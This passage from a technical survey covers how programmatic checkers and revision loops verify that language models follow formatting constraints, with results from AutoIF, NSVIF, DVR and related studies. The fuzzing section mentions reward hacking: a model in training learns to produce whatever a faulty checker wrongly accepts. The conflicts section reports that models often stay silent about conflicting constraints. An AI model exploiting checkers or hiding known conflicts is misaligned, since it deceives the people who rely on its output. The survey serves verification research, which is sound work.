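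| Sample response | Expected verdict | A: fewer than 5 words | B: at most 5 words | C: fewer than 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red leaves. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves fall in autumn. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves fall in late autumn. | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Leaves turn red and yellow in autumn. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Tests passed** | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

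Function C counts characters instead of words. It passes only half of the tests, so AutoIF removes it. Function B makes the off-by-one mistake with "less than", but AutoIF keeps it because it passes three of the four tests.

If the model had written function B twice, only two of the four functions would give the expected verdict on the third sample, and AutoIF would discard the one test that exposes the mistake. Step 5 wouldn't help either, because "at most five words" doesn't contradict "less than five words". The filters can remove a careless error that appears in one function, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

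When AutoIF later applies the surviving functions to a response, the response must pass more than half of them. This gives some protection against a single bad function. With functions A and B, a five-word response passes only one of the two, so AutoIF rejects it.

The threshold of one half is also fairly low. Dong and colleagues found that raising it left less training data but produced better models. They tested each filter by removing it and training a small model on the resulting data. The model's loose IFEval score fell by 1.6 percentage points without step 4 and by 0.8 points without step 5. Both effects are modest, but they suggest that running the code catches more than comparing descriptions of it.

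### Code only when it is exact

AutoIF can discard any constraint it can't check, but a system that handles real requests has to deal with those too. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method for doing this and applies it to 130,000 requests from WildChat.

First, a model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text contain three commas?" To find good questions, it looks at several responses of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. Then, for each question, a model decides whether to write a Python function.

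Under the prompt's instructions, the model should write code only if it is certain that the code will decide the question exactly. Code is limited to matters of syntax and format, such as punctuation, the number of paragraphs or a required keyword. The model should defer everything else to an LLM judge, which the prompt describes as a "reliable and cheap" human expert. The recommended rate of deferral is 95%.

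The prompt includes an example of each decision. In the first, the question is whether a history curriculum includes two midterm exams and a final. The model should defer, because a response could describe the exams in many ways. In the second, the question is whether a text contains any Arabic. The model should write code, because a program can look for characters in the ranges reserved for Arabic script.

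There are no test cases, so the only safeguard on the code is the model's own confidence, which sometimes fails. When one checklist required a translation to be in Spanish, the model wrote a program that accepted a response with a few Spanish words followed by meaningless fragments in several languages. Under the method's own rule, the model probably should not have written a program for this check.

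In this case, the judge's score partly offset the program's. The judge scores every question from 0 to 100, including those that have a program. For those questions, the final score is the average of the judge's score and the program's, which is either 0 or 100. The garbled translation got 100 from the program and 0 from the judge, for an average of 50.

However, averaging makes the score less accurate when the program is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a response has 125 words, the limit is 100, and the judge gives it 100 points. The program correctly gives it 0, but the average is still 50. For a word limit, it would be better to use the program's score alone once the developer has tested the program.

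### A new checker for each request

NSVIF, the system that Su and colleagues tested on VIFBench, writes its checkers when it receives a request and a response. It can therefore handle a constraint that nobody anticipated. The steps are:

1. A model extracts the constraints, summarizes each in one sentence and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. The model labels each constraint as "logic" or "semantic", which correspond to hard and soft constraints.
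3. For a hard constraint, the model plans what the checker will receive, what it will return and how it should behave, and then writes the Python code. For a soft constraint, it writes a short prompt for an LLM judge.
4. The system runs the checkers. If one fails to run, the model can try to repair it, up to three times by default. After that, a judge decides the constraint instead.
5. Z3, a widely used logic solver, combines the verdicts according to the formula.

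The output is a verdict on the whole request and, if the response fails, an explanation that identifies the violated constraint.

Most requests simply list their requirements, so every check has to pass, and a single line of code can combine the results. A solver is more useful when a request contains alternatives or conditions. Suppose a user writes: "Use three bullet points or a single paragraph. If you use the bullet points, leave out commas." With *b* for three bullet points, *p* for a single paragraph and *c* for no commas, the formula is:

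(*b* or *p*) and (if *b*, then *c*)

A single paragraph with commas passes because the rule about commas applies only to the bullet points, while three bullet points with commas fail. A system that required all three checks to pass would reject both responses.

As already noted, all 23 of this system's false passes with GPT-4.1 came from the model altering the response. Su and colleagues also traced the 18 false fails:

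- 12 came from wrong judgments of soft constraints.
- 4 came from the fallback judge, after the model had failed to produce a working checker.
- 1 came from a constraint that the model had added and the user had never set.
- 1 came from altered text, as in the false passes.

All 41 errors came from the steps around the code, not from a program that ran on the right text and miscounted. That is encouraging, but VIFBench has only eight types of hard constraint, and most are simple, such as word counts and keywords.

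Weaker models make more mistakes in those steps. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked part of a constraint, such as an instruction to ignore certain lines when counting words, and then wrote a checker for the wrong rule. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 requests, but it confused hard and soft constraints so often that the full system did worse than a plain judge.

The repair step can't fix this kind of error. A program that judges a topic by searching for a keyword runs without crashing, so nothing prompts the model to reconsider it. One remedy is to combine this approach with a library of existing checkers. NSVIF lets developers add their own functions, so a tested word counter can handle word limits while the model writes code only for unusual requests.

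### Searching for checkers with labeled responses

The three methods above start from the wording of a constraint. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from responses already labeled with the correct verdicts and looks for a small set of Python functions that together reproduce those verdicts.

A model first writes up to three different sets of functions. The system then repeatedly picks the most promising set and has the model revise it. To choose, it gives each set this score:

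score = F1 + α √(log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*)) − β*m* + γ*g*

- F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels.
- *T* is the number of selections so far among all sets, and *t* is the number of times the system has selected this one. The square root is therefore larger for sets that the system has rarely tried.
- *m* is the number of functions in the set, so larger sets lose points.
- *g* is 1 if the set gets more than half of the passing responses and more than half of the failing ones right, and 0 otherwise. This favors sets that don't simply accept or reject everything.
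- α, β and γ are weights, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tuned separately for each task and model.

For example, suppose that all three weights are 0.1, F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the system has made ten selections. The first set has an F1 of 0.60, contains three functions and has been selected three times. The second has an F1 of 0.50, contains two functions and has never been selected. If *g* is 1 for both, their scores are about 0.48 and 0.55, so the system works on the second set next, although the first is currently more accurate.

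Each revision takes two model calls. In the first, a *critic* receives the code and up to ten random examples each of false passes and false fails. It identifies loopholes, rules that are too strict, redundant checks and missing ones, and suggests edits. In the second, a *modifier* receives the critic's comments and the same examples, and writes up to three revised sets of checkers. The system tests these sets on the labeled responses and adds them to the pool. After 20 rounds, it returns the set with the highest F1, using size to choose between sets with similar scores.

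Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried this on 300 responses that GPT-4.1 had written to IFBench prompts. Five models took turns writing and revising the checkers:

| Model that wrote the checkers | F1 before the search | F1 after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7% | 39.5% |

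These numbers aren't comparable with the F1 scores on VIFBench. They appear to be the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing passing responses and one for recognizing failing ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't say so, but it would explain GPT-5.4 mini's two scores, 25.7% and 39.5%. GPT-4.1 satisfied 34.7% of the prompts, so a checker that approved every response would average 25.7%, and one that rejected every response would average 39.5%.

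If that reading is right, GPT-5.4's final checkers scored only about three points higher than a checker that rejects everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers did much better, and they also worked well on responses from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they scored 79.5%, up from 25.1% for the initial set.

Even this result doesn't show that the checkers would work on new constraints. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the scores in the table on the same responses that guided the search, and reported the best run for each model. The second test used new responses but the same types of constraint. The final set from Gemini 3.1 Pro consists largely of about 30 rules that look for IFBench's own phrases in the request, such as a demand to use every standard punctuation mark. If a user worded the same demand differently, the rule might not apply.

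The method also needs labels, which for IFBench came from the benchmark's own hand-written checkers. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could reconstruct existing programs. The method makes more sense when people have judged a few hundred responses but nobody has written down the exact rule they applied.

### Testing a checker before using it

A faulty checker can cancel the benefit of having one. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding errors to the counts their system uses to revise responses. With no feedback, 56.3% of responses met their sentence limit. A correct sentence counter raised the rate to 74.5%, but a counter that was always off by four raised it only to 56.5%. An error of four is very large here, because the limits were only three to five sentences.

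Errors mattered less for word limits, which ranged from 10 to 100 words. A constant error of 20 words reduced the success rate from 88.0% to 82.7%, still above the 68.2% achieved without feedback.

**Examples and boundary values.** The most basic test is to run the checker on a few responses that should pass and a few that should fail. The most informative ones are right at the limit. For "less than 35 words", these have 34 and 35 words. Empty values are worth testing too, as GPT-4o's trouble with the blank title shows. Here are three tests for the functions in the previous section:

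```python
text = " ".join(["leaf"] * 34)

assert count_words(text) < 35
assert not count_words(text + " leaf") < 35
assert count_paragraphs("") == 0
```

The first two succeed, but the third fails because the paragraph counter returns 1 for an empty response. A model that wrote nothing would therefore satisfy "exactly one paragraph".

**Mutated responses.** A programmer tends to test the cases that he or she already had in mind when writing the code. One way around this is to take a response with a known verdict and make small changes to it. Some changes should leave the verdict the same, and others should reverse it. Suppose a response has three bullet points marked with hyphens, and the user asked for exactly three. The bullet counter from the previous section gives these results:

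| Change to the response | Correct verdict | Bullets counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hyphens with asterisks | Pass | 3 | Correct |
| Delete the last bullet point | Fail | 2 | Correct |
| Replace the hyphens with the symbol • | Pass | 0 | False fail |
| Put one space before each hyphen | Pass | 0 | False fail |
| Add a fourth bullet point marked with + | Fail | 3 | False pass |

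Markdown accepts a plus sign as a bullet marker and allows up to three spaces before a marker, but the function doesn't account for either. Adding the plus sign is easy. Allowing the spaces is harder because the function would then count five bullet points in the compost response, where the nested bullets are indented by two spaces. A fix for one case can easily break another, so the developer should rerun all the earlier tests after every change.

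**Fuzzing.** *Fuzzing* means using a program to generate large numbers of such changes. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this to checkers intended as training rewards. A false pass is especially harmful in training because the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

Ray's method runs a loose and a strict version of a checker on the same mutated responses and records both results. The most useful cases are those that the loose version accepts and the strict version rejects. The developer reads these, adds a check to prevent the error, and tests the new version on mutations that weren't used to design the fix.

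Ray tested this on math answers, short programs and commands in JSON. The loose checkers contained deliberate bugs, so their error rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice. The experiment is more useful for showing what each fix achieves. The loosest JSON checker only confirmed that the required fields were present, and in one comparison it accepted 437 of 500 wrong commands. Adding checks one at a time reduced the number of false passes:

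| Check added | False passes remaining |
|---|---|
| The command uses the right tool | 374 |
| The values are correct | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing except the JSON | 0 |

Some plausible checks don't help. For math answers, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false passes from 100 out of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, while a stricter comparison of the numbers removed them all.

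Serious bugs also take very little searching to find. Ray had a program try completions from a fixed pool to see which ones the loose checker rewarded. In 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials, the program needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed, far fewer than a model makes during training.

The same comparison works for formatting constraints. A developer could count the words in a few thousand responses in two ways, by splitting at spaces and by counting unbroken runs of letters and digits. Wherever the two counts lead to different results on whether a response meets its length constraint, the developer has to decide which convention the user would expect.

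A stricter checker isn't always better, because it may avoid false passes by rejecting unusual but valid responses. In an extreme example from Ray, an existing tool called jsonschema got a perfect score by accepting none of 80 wrong commands, but only because it could not read any of them. The test therefore never reached the rules it was meant to examine. Including correct commands would have revealed the problem, but the test had none. A test set needs both invalid responses and valid ones in a variety of layouts.

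## How does a system get from an instruction to a corrected response?

A developer with a set of tested checkers still needs a system that works out which ones apply to a request, runs them, and gets the model to fix the errors they find. Divide-Verify-Refine (DVR), a revision system by Zhang and colleagues, is a useful example because they published its algorithm, its prompts and a sample revision.

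### Choosing the checkers

Suppose a user writes: "Compose a statement about fashion. Use at least five sentences and exactly four bullet points." DVR prepares its checkers in three steps:

1. The model splits the request into single constraints: a topic, a minimum number of sentences and an exact number of bullet points.
2. It matches each constraint to a checker from a fixed list. The sentence and bullet constraints go to short programs. The topic goes to a classifier, a small model trained to sort texts by subject.
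3. It fills in each checker's parameters, which here are "at least 5" for the sentences and "4" for the bullet points.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well four models chose from a list of 21 checkers:

| Model | Requests with exactly the right checkers | Chosen checkers that were right | Needed checkers that the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 93.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.6% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
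| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 98.4% | 96.4% |

Mistral-7B chose exactly the right set of checkers for barely half of the requests, mostly because it left some out. It missed about 19% of the checkers it needed, while only 7% of those it chose were wrong. These scores measure only the choice of checker, so a model can correctly pick the sentence counter and still enter a maximum of 5 for "less than 5", when the maximum should be 4.

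Missing a checker usually does less harm than choosing a wrong one. If the system misses the comma checker, the response is about as likely to be free of commas as it would have been without the system, although a later revision could add one unnoticed. A wrong checker makes the model do something the user never asked for. For example, if the user wants one key phrase in quotation marks and the model picks the checker that requires them around the whole response, the system will keep prompting the model to add the unwanted marks. It is therefore safer to leave a checker out when it is unclear whether it applies.

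Mistakes in the list of constraints can still cancel most of the benefit of revision. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested a similar system in which an LLM judge checks each constraint. Revision raised Mistral-7B's ISR on IFEval from 60.1% to 60.8% when the model listed the constraints itself, and to 64.9% when the researchers supplied the correct list.

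A larger library makes selection only slightly harder. Zhang and colleagues expanded their library to 2,000 checkers by adding descriptions of fictitious ones, such as a validator for citation formats. Llama 3.1 8B described the checker it needed, a search program found the ten descriptions closest in meaning, and the model chose one of them. The right checker was among the ten for 96.1% of 1,000 constraints, and the model chose it for 91.7%. With 100 checkers in the library, the model chose correctly for 93.1%.

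But the fictitious checkers may have been easy to rule out. A real library of that size would probably contain many checkers that resemble each other, such as several kinds of word counter. The 91.7% is also a rate per constraint, so if errors are independent, the model would find all the right checkers for a six-constraint request only about 59% of the time (0.917⁶).

DVR's selection prompt tells the model that every constraint has a valid option in the list. This is true of the researchers' test requests but not of most real ones. Ferraz and colleagues collected 302 requests from real users, and only 6.3% of the constraints in those requests belonged to one of IFEval's 25 types, which DVR's 21 types closely follow. A system for everyday use needs a "none of these" option, or the model will have to assign constraints to the wrong category.

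### The revise loop

Once the checkers are ready, the model writes a first response. DVR then enters a *revise loop*, in which it checks the response, returns feedback to the model and checks the revision. It starts with five attempts:

1. Run every checker on the current response. If they all pass, return it.
2. Pick one constraint that failed.
3. Retrieve examples of past revisions that fixed the same type of constraint.
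4. Give the model the request, the response, the feedback message and the examples, and ask for a revision.
5. Run the checker for that one constraint on the revision. If it passes, store the revision as a new example, make it the current response and reset the number of attempts to five. If it fails, discard the revision and deduct one attempt.
6. If any attempts remain, go back to step 1. Otherwise, return the current response.

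DVR stores examples because different constraints need different edits. Meeting a word limit usually means cutting text, while including a keyword means adding some. DVR picks up to eight examples at random from those for the same type of constraint. The store is empty at first, so DVR starts with five fixed examples. A developer can also fill the store in advance by running DVR on other requests, as Zhang and colleagues did with 6,000 requests.

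The counter resets after each success, so the limit applies to failed attempts in a row. The model doesn't run out of attempts just because a request has many constraints.

The algorithm doesn't specify which failed constraint to pick in step 2. If a developer always picks the first one and the model can't fix it, the system will spend all five attempts on it and never try the others. The developer can avoid this by picking one at random or moving on after a failure.

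### A revision in detail

The sample revision is the text about music mentioned earlier, whose sentence count the model reduced from six to four. The request had six formatting constraints:

- include the keyword "artists"
- highlight at least one key point
- use fewer than five sentences
- use the letter *e* at least four times
- include at least three placeholders in square brackets, such as [name]
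- use at least 23 words

The first response violated only the sentence limit. The model fixed this by deleting the last sentence and joining the two before it.

Deleting the sentence removed one of the response's four placeholders and left three, the minimum required. The message did not mention placeholders, and if the model had followed it literally and deleted the last two sentences, only one would have remained.

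DVR would have accepted that revision too, because step 5 tests only the constraint the model was trying to meet. It would also have stored the revision as a good example. The next full check would have found the missing placeholders, and the model would have had to add two placeholders while still using no more than four sentences.

### When one fix undoes another

In some cases, the model can go back and forth between two violations. Suppose a user asks for at least 60 words in no more than two sentences. This is awkward but possible, since two sentences of 30 words would do. The loop might go like this:

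| Response | Words | Sentences | Next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 41 | 2 | Add at least 19 words. |
| Revision 1 adds a sentence | 62 | 3 | Remove at least 1 sentence. |
| Revision 2 deletes a sentence | 43 | 2 | Add at least 17 words. |
| Revision 3 adds a sentence | 61 | 3 | Remove at least 1 sentence. |

Each revision fixes the problem named in the message, so DVR accepts it and resets the counter. The published algorithm doesn't limit the total number of revisions, so the loop might never end.

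DVR includes the original request each time, but a message covering both constraints would probably help more, such as "Add at least 19 words, but keep to two sentences."

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* that both DVR and DeCRIM often break one constraint while fixing another. They tested DeCRIM, but not DVR, with GPT-4o on three benchmarks. DeCRIM reconciled competing constraints in 54% to 68% of cases, compared with 29% to 41% without revision.

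Their own method checks for such conflicts before the model writes its answer. It samples several responses, estimates whether meeting one constraint makes meeting another less likely, and adds an instruction that reconciles the two. If a text must be comprehensive but under 200 words, for example, the added instruction might be to use bullet points for the key details. The method reconciled 74% to 85% of the conflicts.

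Another option is to reject revisions that break a constraint the response already met. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a loop for repairing AI-written code that reruns earlier checks in every round. Each round has to reduce the number of violations without breaking anything that already passed. Under this rule, the system would reject revision 1 in the table, and the model would have to find another way to add words.

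The same loop also groups related violations and sends them to the model together, so fixing a dozen may take only one round. DVR fixes one constraint at a time, which makes it easier to find matching examples but can require many more calls to the model.

Rejecting every revision that breaks something may be too strict, because the next round can often repair the damage. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied repairs to code that sets up servers and cloud services, and found that when the loop reversed damage from an earlier fix, it did so in the next round 80.4% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to let the loop continue from an imperfect revision but keep a copy of the best response so far.

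### Constraints that depend on each other

Splitting a request into single constraints can also lose information. If a request for four bullet points with two sentences each becomes "four bullet points" and "two sentences", a correct response fails the second constraint because it has eight sentences. The two constraints are almost impossible to satisfy together.

To avoid this, the system has to record which part of the response each constraint applies to. *LIFT* does this for sections of a document. For bullet points, the message could then identify the one that failed: "Bullet point 3 has 1 sentence, required 2. Add 1."

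The order of revisions also matters. It makes sense to correct the number of bullet points first, because otherwise the model may fix a bullet point that it later deletes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DVR treats constraints as independent, and say that dependent ones would need different priorities.

### Constraints that can't all be met

Some requests are impossible to satisfy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found an IFEval prompt that requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas. More revisions can't help, so the system should check for such conflicts before it starts the loop.

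The system also has to distinguish conflicting constraints from difficult ones. *SEIF* (2026) treats two constraints as conflicting only if no possible response could meet both. For example, "one sentence" conflicts with "three paragraphs". Fitting a large amount of required information into a tight word limit, or writing 60 words in two sentences, is difficult but possible.

When two constraints limit the same quantity, code can compare the ranges they allow. "Exactly five sentences" allows only 5, while "at least ten sentences" allows 10 or more, so no response can meet both. For constraints of different types, a developer can list known conflicts, such as requiring both valid JSON and a Markdown heading. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that, before deciding whether to retry, uses a logic solver to tell whether an answer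 has violated the constraints or whether no answer could satisfy them.

Impossible pairs of constraints may be less common than possible pairs that models handle badly. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 constraints. Fifteen pairs were impossible, and nine of these involved JSON. On about 12% of the other 216 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed significantly more often than its results on the single constraints would predict.

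For example, Sonnet always succeeded when asked only for exactly five bullet points or only for an "Assumptions" section with at least two items, but it never succeeded when asked for both. The counting rule is probably the cause, because the items in the section may also count as bullet points. If they do, two items in the section and three bullet points elsewhere would satisfy both constraints, and a message giving the total number of bullet points could help the model find this solution.

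If constraints really do conflict, the best response is usually to ask the user which one matters more. Models often recognize conflicts but don't mention them. In *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average F1 score of 87.3% when asked whether requests contained conflicting constraints. But when asked to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, it mentioned them only 45% of the time. GPT-4o answered 97.5% of such requests without mentioning any conflict.

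When prompted to look for conflicts first, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests that contained a conflict, but also on 40% of those that did not. Comparing numerical ranges in code avoids these false alarms, as long as the model has extracted the numbers correctly.

When there is no user to ask, for instance because a program sends the requests automatically, Anand and Chattaraj suggest dropping the less important constraint and reporting the omission, although they have not tested this.

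### When to stop and what to return

The loop should stop when every check passes, but it also needs a rule for stopping when some checks keep failing. DVR stops after five failed attempts in a row, and a loop that uses this rule should also limit the total number of attempts. Ferraz and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, although most revisions happened in the first.

Other stopping rules depend on progress. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* recommends stopping and asking a person for help when the number of violations hasn't fallen for three rounds. That would end the loop in the table above after revision 3, because every version has one violation. *Does Fixing Break Security?* suggests stopping when the share of checks passed rises by less than half a percentage point in two consecutive rounds. For a response with only a few constraints, this means stopping after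 two rounds without improvement.

When DVR runs out of attempts, it returns the last revision it accepted, which may not be the best one. Suppose a response is too long but otherwise correct. The model shortens it but drops two required keywords, and DVR accepts the revision because the length is now right. If the next five attempts fail, DVR returns this revision with two violations, even though the original response had only one.

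To prevent this, the system can save every version with its results and return the one with the fewest violations, though some violations matter more than others. If the text is going into a form that cuts it off at 100 words, a response with one bullet point too many is better than one that is too long.

If two versions do equally well, the earlier one is probably safer, because revisions can make the content worse. Ferraz and colleagues had a judge model compare responses before and after revision on IFEval. Even when the revisions were based on feedback from the benchmark's own checkers, the judge preferred the original in 30.6% of cases and the revision in 20.4%. The system should also list any constraints that the returned version still fails, since the checkers have already identified them.

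### Letting the model run the checks itself

DVR needs a library of checkers and software to run them. Song, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ProgCo*, tried a method that can work without either. The model writes a checking program for each request, then works through the code line by line to predict its output. If it predicts a failure, the model turns that result into feedback and revises its response. The loop ends when the check passes or after a set number of rounds, which was three in the main test.

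Since no computer has to run the program, it can call functions that don't exist. For a request to write a letter in lowercase, the model wrote a program that called `is_structured_as_letter` without defining that function. When the model reached that line, it judged whether the response looked like a letter. The method can therefore cover soft constraints as well as hard ones.

This flexibility can even help with format. One request was for a joke with a title in double angular brackets. The response began with `<<title>>`, followed by the actual title outside the brackets. A program that looked for any text between double brackets would have accepted this, but the model correctly identified the title as misplaced.

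On IFEval, three rounds of this method raised GPT-4o's ISR from 83.0% to 87.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 73.8% to 77.8%. Checking the response against a checklist in ordinary language helped less, raising the scores to 85.8% and 75.1%. Simply telling Llama to reflect on its response and rewrite it lowered its score to 65.3%. Writing the requirements as code seems to help a model check them, even if nothing runs the code.

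The model still has to count words itself, however, with the problems described earlier. When Song and colleagues let GPT-4o pass complex numerical operations to a real Python program, its ISR rose further, from 87.8% to 91.3%. They attribute the gain to more precise feedback on constraints such as word counts and keywords.

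## How much does checker feedback help, and which part of it matters?

Zhang and colleagues tested DVR on 6,000 requests that they built for the purpose. Each asked for a text on some topic and added between one and six constraints, with 1,000 requests for each number. Four open-weight models wrote the responses. The table gives the ISR without revision and with DVR, after the researchers had filled its store of past revisions using other requests:

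| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% → 95.0% | 34.1% → 66.6% | 6.3% → 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% → 95.4% | 56.4% → 77.0% | 20.4% → 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 95.2% | 62.5% → 79.2% | 25.3% → 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% → 98.2% | 72.4% → 88.7% | 35.9% → 64.2% |

With one constraint, the three Llama models gained only 3 to 6 percentage points because they had little room to improve. With six, they gained 24 to 28 points. But the share of Llama 3.1 8B's failures that DVR removed fell from about half with one constraint to a third with six. The model still failed half of the six-constraint requests after revision.

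On IFEval, DVR raised Mistral-7B's ISR from 47.3% to 60.4%.

The improvement also depends on the type of constraint. These are per-constraint rates for two of the models:

| Constraint type | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50.4% → 73.2% | 68.6% → 83.6% |
| Language of the response | 69.1% → 81.8% | 82.0% → 89.8% |
| Upper or lower case | 70.1% → 81.3% | 83.0% → 90.7% |
| Keywords and letter counts | 76.0% → 84.2% | 84.9% → 88.8% |
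| No commas | 24.3% → 72.9% | 97.0% → 98.0% |

Length constraints were the hardest type for Llama 3.1 8B both before and after revision. Mistral-7B had even more trouble leaving out commas, but its success rate on that constraint tripled after revision. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the comma checker's message, which shows where each comma is.

They also report that Llama 3.1 8B with DVR beat OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo on six-constraint requests, by 49.6% to 42.6%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4-turbo, because Llama's initial prompt included five worked examples and GPT-4-turbo's included none. Without examples or revision, Llama's ISR was 6.3%. The examples alone added 19 points, and DVR then added another 24. Developers who haven't put examples in the prompt should probably try that first, since it needs no revision loop.

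### Separating the sources of the gain

A revise loop gives the model more attempts as well as feedback, and some of those attempts would succeed without any feedback. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared DVR with simpler methods that also had five trials. One was *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several responses from scratch and the system keeps the one that does best on the checks. The results for six constraints were:

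| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 6.3% | 20.4% | 25.3% | 35.9% |
| Model criticizes its own response | 5.8% | 20.9% | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 6.8% | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.7% |
| Revision with a pass/fail signal | 10.7% | 30.7% | 37.2% | 52.1% |
| Revision with the failed constraint named | 18.1% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 61.3% |
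| Revision with full messages and stored examples | 23.4% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 64.2% |

Self-criticism made no clear difference. With 1,000 requests per level, a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

For the three Llama models, rejection sampling produced 40% to 52% of DVR's total gain, even though it gives the model no feedback. Telling the model whether its response passed or failed added almost nothing. In both setups, the checker helped mainly by identifying a good response when the model happened to write one.

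Sampling has limits, however. If Llama 3.1 8B had a 25.3% chance of success on every attempt at every request, at least one of five attempts would succeed 77% of the time. The actual success rate was 36.3%, which suggests that the model tends to fail the same requests repeatedly. Some failures may also have occurred because the system chose the wrong checkers and so kept the wrong response.

Naming the failed constraint improved results by 6 to 11 points over a pass/fail signal alone. Full messages and stored examples added another 3 to 6 points. The 70B model gained the least from the messages and examples, perhaps because it is better at working out corrections on its own.

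The last row changes both the message and the examples. In a further test on the three smaller models, Zhang and colleagues removed the detailed messages, the stored examples, or both, and found that each part contributed to the gain. Filling the store in advance mattered less. When DVR started with an empty store and five fixed examples, Llama 3.1 8B still reached 49.2% and Mistral-7B 23.6%, although Llama 3 8B dropped from 46.9% to 43.8%.

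On 20 requests with six constraints, Mistral-7B took an average of 5.9 seconds for a single response and 33.9 seconds with DVR. Rejection sampling took about as long, at 32.3 seconds, and revision with feedback that named only the failed constraint took 38.0. So the detailed messages did not make revision slower, perhaps because they led to fewer failed attempts. Requests that pass the first check take almost no extra time.

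### How exact the count has to be

The experiments with faulty counters, described earlier, help show which part of a message matters. Revision had no benefit when the sentence counter was always off by four, but it kept most of its benefit when the word counter was off by 20. This difference probably comes from how the errors interact with the limits.

Both counters overcounted words, which does harm only when the constraint sets a minimum. If the constraint is "less than 50 words", a counter that adds 20 makes the model cut the text to 29 words or fewer, which still meets the limit. With "at least 50 words", the same counter accepts a 30-word response.

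A sentence counter that adds four to the true count always returns at least five, because every response has at least one sentence. Since no sentence limit was higher than five, it passes every response under an "at least" limit and fails every response under a "less than" limit. Its result doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so its feedback can't help.

Random errors in the counts were similarly harmful. When Zhang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 20 words, 81.5% of responses met their word limit, 6.5 percentage points fewer than with a correct counter. With random errors of about four sentences, 60.5% met their sentence limit, 14 points fewer.

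Revision can still help when one checker is wrong but the others work. In the sentence test, 10.2% of responses met all their constraints without revision, compared with 42.8% after revision with a correct counter and 31.3% with the counter that was off by four.

These tests are also a rough guide to what happens when the user and the checker count differently. In DVR's other experiments, the same kind of program guided the revisions and scored the results, so feedback and scoring always used the same definition of a word or a sentence. A user who counts differently would see smaller gains. The loss might be slight for a minimum or maximum word count, but for an exact count, even a difference of one means the feedback directs the model to the wrong target.

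### Explanations compared with a pass/fail signal

Su and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. They chose nine VIFBench requests that the model had failed, each with two to ten constraints. In one condition, the model received NSVIF's explanation, which identifies the violated constraint and, for a hard constraint, includes the checker's code. In the other, it was told only that its response had failed.

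When the feedback included explanations, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine responses in fewer than five rounds. With only a pass/fail signal, it corrected five in fewer than three rounds and a sixth after 11, but failed to correct the other three within 15 rounds. Errors in total word count and tone were among the hardest to fix.

Nine requests are too few to establish whether explanations help. The two conditions ended differently on three of them, and explanations did better each time. If explanations made no difference, all three would still favor the same condition one time in four. The direction matches DVR's results, but the trial can't show how large the advantage is.

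Evidence from planning and puzzles is less favorable to detailed feedback. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds and checked its answers with reliable software. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph coloring, it colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The fourth task is Blocksworld disguised with unfamiliar words.

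After a wrong answer, the model received a pass/fail signal, a description of the first error, or a list of all the errors, for up to 15 rounds. In the last two columns, it received no feedback and simply answered the original question again, up to 15 or 25 times, until an answer passed:

| Task | One answer | Pass/fail | First error | All errors | 15 fresh answers | 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
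| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

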